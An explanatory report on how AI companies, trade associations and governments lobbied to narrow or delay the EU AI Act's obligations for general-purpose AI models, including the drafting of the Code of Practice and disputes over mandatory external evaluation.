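# The industry campaign to delay the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models

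## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply in stages after that. Most of the Act deals with uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. That chapter imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market.

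Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies, trade associations and European chief executives tried to narrow or postpone that chapter. They lobbied on the drafts of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties. In mid-2025 they published letters asking the EU to "stop the clock", or postpone duties already in law. They then lobbied on the digital omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. They argued in part that nobody yet understood or could measure the risks of these models well enough to regulate them. The strength of that argument depends on what the rules require and when they apply.

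### Two tiers of duty

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. This definition has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, added one in its guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much computation. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, so most fine-tuning does not make a company a provider.

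The European Commission's text of *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for models. They must provide a separate set of information to companies that build on the model. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public are exempt from the first two duties.

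Nothing in that list obliges anyone to make a model safer. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis from a university research centre, found only one substantive requirement in the lower tier, the one on copyright. The heavier duties sit in Article 55 and bind only providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*, these providers must also:

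- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

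The first duty requires providers to evaluate their models according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty depends on such protocols existing, so a company that thinks they do not has an obvious objection. Article 55 does not mention external assessment, meaning evaluation by people independent of the provider. That became a point of contention once the Code's drafters added it.

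### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, without naming a particular danger. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

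Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model falls into the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Because capability is hard to judge, the Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

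A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate of that number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

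6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. The same model would have stayed below it if Meta had stopped training at about 4 trillion tokens. Meta released the weights publicly, but the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model still lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the upper-tier duties stop applying from then on. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

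Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a provider can calculate it before training ends and without testing the model, so classification does not have to wait for better tests. A fixed threshold does become outdated, however, as more models cross it. Using estimates by the research group Epoch, Stanford CRFM counted eight models above the threshold in August 2024, from seven developers. In July 2025 *From Code to Compliance*, a think-tank brief (Soder and Prović, 2025), put the number at about 33 and contrasted this with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected the upper tier to cover. That mismatch is smaller than it looks, because one provider often has several models, but the number of models has still grown. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the threshold "initial" and provides for it to change as hardware and algorithms improve, and Article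 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 it was still 10^25.

### The calendar

The legislators set the dates as intervals from the law's entry into force. When the European Parliament adopted the law in March 2024, it gave these intervals in *Artificial Intelligence Act* as nine months for codes of practice and twelve months for the rules on general-purpose AI.

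| Date | What the Act set for general-purpose models | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice due | Article 56(9) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines | Articles 101 and 113 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | Article 111(3) |

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. Companies had a fair complaint about the timing, but the duties never depended on the Code. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 113*, which sets out the original timetable, contains no such condition. The legislators had also foreseen a late or inadequate code, and Article 56(9), as the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces it, allowed the Commission to issue common rules of its own in that case.

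A provider that released a general-purpose model in September 2025 had to comply with the Act from the first day, but the Commission could not fine it for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the Commission's powers, which include demanding information or access to a model for evaluation, requiring measures against a risk, and restricting or recalling a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office presents these powers as a fallback for when "technical compliance dialogues" with a provider are not enough. Providers of older models have more time to comply. Meta, for example, has until August 2027 for Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024.

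Anyone who asked to "stop the clock" in mid-2025 could have meant postponing the duties themselves, postponing the fines, or giving providers of older models more time to comply. Postponing the duties would have mattered most for models released in the following year.

### What a signature on the Code is worth

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how often, by what method, or how much mitigation is enough. Normally, European standards bodies would supply these details in harmonised standards, which are technical specifications a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Soder and Prović note that such standards take years to develop, but the model duties were due twelve months after the Act entered into force. The Code was the stopgap, because Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until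 a harmonised standard exists.

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the final Code as a non-binding document with 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the Code, and companies were among the many participants who commented on the drafts.

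A provider that does not sign the Code keeps every duty in the Act but loses the ready-made way of showing that it has met them. It must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and cited "legal uncertainties", as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported. Soder and Prović expected non-signatories to face closer scrutiny, and they pointed out that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to read the Act. If so, officials will compare a non-signatory's alternative with the Code. The Commission can also give the Code general validity throughout the EU by an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of member states' representatives rejects it.

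The Commission also said that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This promise was probably worth less than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year. The lasting benefit of signing was predictability. By 2026, most of the relevant providers had signed.

This explains why companies put so much effort into the wording of a voluntary code. Signatories have to spend money to implement a measure in the Code, and companies that don't sign may have to explain to the Commission why they haven't adopted it. If the measure is deleted from a draft, both groups avoid these burdens.

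### Rules for models and rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules have different start dates, although press reports often describe "the AI Act" as a whole as being delayed. The Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive uses or in regulated products, separately from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Act classes these systems as high-risk because of their use, but it puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier because of its capability, regardless of how anyone uses it.

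If a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of an OpenAI model, the two companies have duties under different chapters of the Act. OpenAI must document the model, have a copyright policy and, if the model is above the threshold, meet further requirements such as evaluation. The recruitment firm, as the tool's provider, has the duties for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data governance and human oversight.

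The rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the digital omnibus later moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The omnibus did not change the start date of the obligations for general-purpose models, which the Commission described as "already applicable" when it proposed the amendment in November 2025. The delay to the high-risk rules is therefore not evidence that model providers got what they asked for.

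The confusion also affects the arguments for delay. In 2025, manufacturers waiting for harmonised standards on high-risk systems had a different problem from model providers, who had a Code of Practice from 10 July. Letters that asked for a pause to the whole Act drew on both problems.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

Most of these arguments predate the Act. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, sorted applications by risk. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, didn't fit that scheme well because one model can serve thousands of applications. In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled on lighter, separate duties for "foundation models", a term then used for many of the models the final Act covers as GPAI models.

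That month about 150 European business figures answered with an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and the Parliament. They included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They argued mainly that the draft would burden companies with disproportionate costs and drive investment out of Europe. They also wrote that because "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI, the law should state broad principles and leave the rest to an expert body that could adapt as risks became clear. They still called safety testing before the release of new models a requirement "that must be enforced".

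During the final negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission, companies lobbied on the text line by line. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to national governments. The document copied the negotiators' working format, with a column for each institution's position and "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go. The group also published papers in which Microsoft asked for references to independent experts to be removed. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The count is good evidence of access, but it does not show which parts of the text changed as a result.

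Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) is the fullest early statement of the objection that the science is immature. Google opposed a compute threshold because, it said, better algorithms and smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones were making computation a less reliable indicator of capability. It wanted legislators to classify models by their performance in evaluations, but it also described evaluations as "still very nascent". It opposed mandatory testing by outsiders because testers had no settled standards, qualified people were scarce, and testers would see the secrets of competing firms.

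There is some tension here, because if evaluations are too new to be a legal duty, they are also a shaky basis for deciding whom the law covers. Google proposed leaving the definitions, thresholds and methods to a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and experts. The point about compute has held up reasonably well, and the legislators partly addressed it by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The objection about secrets is different because scientific progress would not resolve it.

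In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quoted their joint paper as favouring "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposing "un-tested norms". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three wanted no sanctions at first. France and Germany had national developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, had helped start the June letter.

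The dispute put the whole Act in doubt for some weeks, until negotiators resolved it in December. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the compromise was close to a Commission proposal for a middle way between tiered rules and codes of conduct. The resisting governments got a code, but one backed by binding duties and fines. Google lost on the compute threshold but got a code of practice for the technical detail, and Article 55 did not require outside testing. Negotiators agreed that providers must evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, but left the practical details to the Code.

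### Four arguments

The lobbying papers of 2024 to 2026 mix their reasons, often within one paragraph. Four claims recur, and they are worth separating because different events would resolve them.

- The *argument from immature science* is the claim that a duty should be dropped, softened or delayed because the risk is poorly understood or cannot yet be measured reliably. Google's remarks on evaluations in 2023 are an example. Better measurement would answer it.
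- The *argument from missing guidance* is the claim that a duty should wait because the code, guidelines or standards explaining it are unfinished. Publishing the document answers it, though companies may still want time to read it.
- The *argument from legal overreach* is the claim that the Code demands more than the AI Act does. One can check it by laying the two texts side by side, and in the end only a court can settle it.
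- The *argument from competitiveness* is the claim that the rules cost Europe investment, innovation or market position. The June 2023 letter rests mainly on this one. No date or document disposes of it, so it can support a delay of any length.

The first two are the easiest to confuse, since a standard may be missing because the science it needs doesn't exist yet. The difference is whether a finished document would satisfy the objector. A company that writes "we cannot comply until the Code is out" is asking for guidance. If it writes that no code could yet specify a reliable test, it is making a claim about the science, and evidence about what model evaluations can do is relevant to whether that claim is right.

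## How AI companies took part in drafting the Code of Practice

The Code's drafters had to decide questions the AI Act had left open, such as how often a provider must test a model, who may do the testing and what the provider must report. AI companies took part in the drafting by invitation between September 2024 and July 2025. They also lobbied outside the drafting process by sending papers to national ministries and issuing public statements.

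### Who wrote the text

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited providers and companies that build on their models, as well as trade associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics, to apply to join an assembly called the Plenary. It required organisations to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. Providers also had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps to do so. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

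The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote the Code. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, one with identifying and assessing systemic risks, one with technical measures against those risks, and one with risk management inside companies. There were no votes, and the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants sent them, so they had wide discretion over which comments to follow.

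The chairs started from almost 430 answers to a public consultation. For each draft, they were to publish the text, discuss it online with the working groups, meet the providers separately, collect written comments and then redraft.

| Draft | Published | Working groups met | Workshops for providers | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | – | – | 23 October 2024 | Consultation, summer 2024 |
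| First | 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | Before the second draft | 28 November |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 20 January | 15 January |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | 30 March |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – |

The AI Office had planned to finish the Code in April 2025. The third draft was already late, since the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) had announced it for the week of 17 February.

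### How a written comment reached the chairs

Participants commented through an online form. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its completed form for the first draft. Respondents rated each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to keeping it largely as it was. They could explain the rating and propose changes in boxes of up to 2,000 characters. Each organisation could submit one form, and the AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential. It also asked respondents to repeat in the boxes anything they included in attachments, to make sure that the chairs engaged with it.

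Google was given the same form and character limit as a writers' association, but only providers were asked which items of documentation would cost them the most to supply and which they would prefer to keep from the public.

The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher, later asked the Commission for the files in a request published on AsktheEU, a website for access to EU documents. In the request, he put the number of general forms at about 229 for the second draft and 158 for the third. The AI Office also used separate forms for individual working groups in those rounds, so the drop does not prove that participants lost interest.

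### The workshops for providers

Providers could also talk to the chairs directly. The first workshop took place three weeks before the initial draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask questions based partly on the companies' consultation answers. The discussion followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the Plenary.

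Article 56 of the Act gave a legal basis for treating providers differently. It lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, reads this as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a more limited one. The chairs also had a practical reason to ask providers whether a test was feasible, since providers would be the ones running it. But providers had an interest in the answer, so it mattered whether other participants could check what they told the chairs.

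### What the campaign groups found

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of how the Code was drafted. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had given to national governments.

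The AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations. According to the investigation, the reported list of those invited to the provider workshops included 15 US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. These 15 made up nearly half the list, so it had a little over 30 names in total. Mistral AI and the Finnish developer SiloAI were also on it. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and the groups' sources said that the AI Office never sent them the promised minutes. Carvalho's request refers to five sets of minutes, so they did exist.

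Other participants had few ways to contribute in the working group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand on a platform called Slido and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. The Commission's account of the November meetings is more positive and describes verbal feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for a speaking slot. The investigation found that the deadline for applying sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

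Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one on 24 March 2025, six days before the final deadline for comments and in the week when providers were due to have their fourth round of workshops. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for the workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) and praised their "openness and constructive approach". But BEUC also acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes by then.

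Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about the investigation, denied any "structural favouring". In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet reported for Euronews that Regnier said everyone had used the same channels and had been given "the same opportunity to engage". That is hard to reconcile with the call from the Commission's own AI Office, which promised providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

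### The contractors

The investigation also looked at the consultants who supported the AI Office: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Earlier reporting had indicated that none of Wavestone's clients were model providers. The two groups found that Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and had given it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get a say in the think tank's research priorities.

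Insiders said that the contractors mostly handled logistics, such as communications and preparing meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The work on comments is more worrying because a summary can leave things out, though the investigation did not identify a comment that the contractors had dropped or distorted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He described them as "not illegal" but said they could be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two contractors did not reply.

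In June the groups asked the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, to look at the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected a contractor with a vested interest.

### Google's complaint, and the limits of the investigation

Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". The campaign groups that reported the remark called it superficial.

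Google was right that providers were outnumbered, by about ten other organisations to one. This mattered less than the ratio suggests because the chairs did not decide by majority vote. The exception was the votes on Slido questions, in which a few dozen providers could easily lose to hundreds of rightsholders and civil society groups. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry in February 2025, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". In fact, the AI Office had recruited academics and other independent experts as chairs.

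The evidence of unequal access is strong, because much of it comes from the Commission itself. The groups' larger claim, that large technology companies used this access to weaken the Code, is harder to establish. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence, and they chose whom to interview and which papers to highlight. Their evidence is mainly that companies asked for changes which then appeared in the next draft, but the chairs may have had other reasons for making them. The groups' best example is large-scale discrimination, which the chairs removed from the list of mandatory risks after Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words. According to a paper Google sent to a German ministry, the chairs had themselves raised the idea as an open question in their feedback form.

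Companies did not get everything they asked for. In April Microsoft told the German government that it wanted model-specific adequacy assessments removed and external assessment made optional. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the Code's drafts in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank. They found that the final Code dropped the "adequacy assessments" in earlier drafts but kept external assessment of models.

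A proper test would compare all the requests, from every kind of participant, with all the changes. Outsiders couldn't do this at the time because the forms were confidential. When Carvalho asked for the files in December 2025, the Commission took two months to reply substantively, and then proposed narrowing the request to 15 documents. It sent some files later.

### The last three months

After 30 March 2025 the chairs worked on the final text without publishing another draft. A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists a workshop for providers, a meeting of the AI Board (which represents the member states) and a joint closing event, all between 30 June and 3 July.

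The most serious allegation about access concerns this period. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Both were well placed to hear of such meetings, since Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until earlier that year and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a think tank. However, their article is an opinion piece that gives no dates or documents. Regnier's denial does not settle the matter either, because it came two months earlier. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups also complained of a lack of transparency from around the third draft, but they judged that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully.

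Providers could also exert influence outside meetings by refusing to sign the Code. In February 2025, five months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the campaign groups, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU judged the Code's success by its signatures, which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. Other participants could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but its signature was not needed for the Code.

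The threat not to sign worked only to the extent that officials wanted the major companies as signatories. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures.

### Papers sent to German ministries

Companies also lobbied national governments, which had their own role in the process. The AI Board was to assess the finished Code together with the AI Office, and the chairs had presented the first draft to a group of national experts in November 2024. A ministry that accepted a company's objections could raise them there.

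Most of this lobbying is hard to trace, but Germany's lobby register records papers that companies send to the federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024, RV0006766), covers its lobbying on the AI Act as a whole. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2024, RV0009286), deals specifically with the Code. The two entries list 13 papers in total.

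| Sent | Company | Recipient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Google | Economy ministry | 11 pages |
| 13 December 2024 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 4 pages |
| 15 January 2025 | Google | Economy ministry | 102 pages |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | Two papers, 10 and 2 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | Finance ministry | Two papers, 7 and 2 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | Members of the Bundestag | 1 page |
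| 25 February 2025 | Google | Digital ministry | 7 pages |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 5 pages |
| 6 June 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 8 pages |
| 23 June 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 3 pages |
| 20 October 2025 | Microsoft | Digital ministry | 5 pages |

The dates of the papers closely follow the drafting schedule. Google sent its first paper on the day of the first provider workshop and its 102-page paper on the day comments on the second draft were due. The longer paper may be a copy of its answers to the form. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* went to the economy ministry on 8 April, so the company could still submit its views this way nine days after the official comment period had closed. Microsoft's entry is broad, so its papers from June and October may concern other parts of the Act.

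On 25 February, Google sent the digital ministry a seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Every page is marked "confidential", but anyone can now read the paper in the register. It presents the "shared feedback" of several unnamed model providers. They objected to measures on copyright, reporting and outside testing, and urged the chairs to change them before the third draft, which they expected to be close to final.

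This paper helps to explain the identical wording that the campaign groups noticed. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which the economy ministry had received two weeks earlier, shares a sentence on technical documentation with the joint paper, word for word. The providers had evidently agreed on common text and also used it under their own names. Joint positions are ordinary lobbying, but an official who received similar objections from Google and Microsoft could have taken them for independent judgements by two competitors.

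The register shows that a ministry received a paper, but not whether anyone there read it or repeated its points in Brussels. It also covers only Germany, although companies and their associations wrote to other governments too. For example, the campaign groups obtained a paper on the Code from the employers' federation BusinessEurope that a Swedish ministry had received.

### Public pressure from trade associations

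Trade associations made their case publicly. On 19 December 2024, the day the second draft came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) published *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), which warned that a "rushed process" was "about to derail" and urged the Commission to "take control". CCIA Europe accused the chairs of legal overreach, saying they had revived ideas that legislators had rejected. It also said that participants had only 10 days to review the first draft, and that it was unclear how the chairs had dealt with hundreds of responses within two weeks.

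These figures are roughly right. Participants had 14 days, or ten working days, and the chairs published the next draft three weeks after the deadline. The chairs did not really dispute the point, and in their opening statement to the *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they cited the "short timeframe" as the reason for concentrating on clarifications and essential details. They gave participants 27 days for the next round, including Christmas and New Year. Civil society groups faced the same short deadlines with fewer people. The European Writers' Council complained privately to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure".

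After the third draft, the associations turned to the content. Twelve of them called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step in an open letter reported in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US government also pushed back against the Code in a letter from its Mission to the EU, which the Commission confirmed in late April that it had received. In May, a joint industry statement published by the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025) asked for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" final text and warned that companies might otherwise not take part. It also asked the Commission to give companies "sufficient time to comply".

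By the summer, the complaint had changed from haste to delay. On 10 July, CCIA Europe responded to the final Code by referring to "months of major delays and missed deadlines". The two complaints are compatible, because each round was short but the process as a whole ran late. Longer rounds would have delayed the Code further unless the chairs had produced one fewer draft. The chairs had written in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they would need additional time for consultation. Because the start date was fixed at 2 August, each extra week of drafting left providers one week less to prepare.

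## The argument that evaluation science was too immature for mandatory outside testing

The third draft of the Code required providers to have independent outsiders assess their most advanced models before release, with some exceptions. Microsoft objected in its paper of 8 April 2025, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, arguing in part that the science of evaluation was too immature for such a requirement.

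Microsoft called AI evaluation science and standards "nascent". It said that few outside experts could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that criteria for judging whether an external test is valid were still in development. It argued that a mandate would therefore use up limited risk-management resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes", and asked the chairs to make external assessment optional.

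Microsoft first argued that mandatory outside testing would go beyond the AI Act, because the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say who must do it, and Recital 114 mentions both internal and external testing. It made these claims about the science second, introducing them with "Moreover". Better science would therefore not have been enough to satisfy Microsoft, because its legal objection would still have stood.

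Providers had made a similar point earlier. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs recorded that providers objected to strict mandates because the "ecosystem remains nascent", and in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they wrote that they were still hearing this objection. The chairs did not name the companies, so the drafts don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

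"Ecosystem" here means the organisations and people who could do the testing. Microsoft claimed both that there were too few testers and that the tests were unreliable. These are different problems, since money and training can fix a shortage of testers but won't necessarily make the tests reliable.

### The other company papers

Microsoft's February 2025 paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, was milder. It objected to the terms on which outside assessors would get access to models, but did not ask for outside assessment before release to become optional. The terms included enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" use of the model. Microsoft said these went far beyond the industry's "still-evolving norms", in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules.

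The same paper warned against "locking in" current practice, but its main example concerned providers' own testing. The second draft had suggested that providers devote a set percentage of engineering hours to certain work, and Microsoft thought this would discourage providers from automating that work. The chairs dropped such targets from the third draft because providers could game them or they did not suit many providers.

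The joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (SG2503100010 in the German lobby register) went further than Microsoft had in February. It is unsigned and has no list of names. Google's filing and the wording shared with Microsoft suggest that it came from those two companies. Microsoft's April paper also contains, almost unchanged, its sentence about a risk being hard to measure at the level of the model, but applies it to a different risk. Nothing in the document connects it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon, so it is not evidence of what those companies wanted.

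The joint paper objected to outside testing mainly on grounds of security, trade secrets and legal scope, and made little use of the argument that evaluation science was too immature. The providers called "grey-box and white-box access" a red line. White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's weights and internal activations, and grey-box access reveals part of this. The providers wanted to limit outside testers to an API, an interface for sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. They also wanted to decide whether the results became public.

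Their proposed amendment on when to use outsiders looks like a small edit. The second draft required outside assessment of a risk if either of two conditions held:

- the provider could not show that the model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market, or
- the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

The joint paper copied both conditions nearly word for word, but replaced "or" with a requirement that "both criteria are met". It also had the Code only encourage outside assessment rather than require it. A company with a strong safety team and a model with new dangerous capabilities had to bring in outsiders under the draft, but not under the amendment, because it had the expertise in-house. The companies most likely to build a model with new risks also tend to have the largest safety teams, so the two conditions would rarely have been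 met together.

Google gave members of the Bundestag a one-page paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which describes outside assessment as an undifferentiated, bureaucratic requirement that applied "bei jedem Entwicklungsschritt" (at every step of development) and contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. The paper does not mention the state of the science, although Google had made that argument itself in 2023. It also overstates what the draft required. The pre-release duty applied only to a subset of risks, and after release the draft asked only for exploratory testing by outsiders.

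Of these four papers, only Microsoft's April paper used the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason to make outside testing optional. The papers proposed that the chairs delete duties, narrow them or make them voluntary, but none proposed a later start date. The closest to a request for delay was Microsoft's suggestion that criteria for evaluators' qualifications stay optional "until verifiable standards are developed".

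### Testing the inference

Microsoft's argument can be set out like this:

1. The science of evaluating models is new, and there are no settled criteria for a valid external test.
2. Few outsiders are able to assess systemic risks in models.
3. A mandate would therefore use scarce resources without clear benefit.
4. A code should not require something that costs scarce resources without clear benefit.
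5. So external assessment should be optional.

Whether the first two premises are true depends on the evidence about evaluations. Even if they are, the step from them to the third is weak.

The first premise applies to internal tests as much as external ones. If nobody knows how to tell whether a test for dangerous biological capabilities is valid, a provider's own staff don't know either. Yet the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, and Microsoft accepted that requirement. The argument needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about outside testing in particular, namely that outside tests are less reliable or less useful than internal ones.

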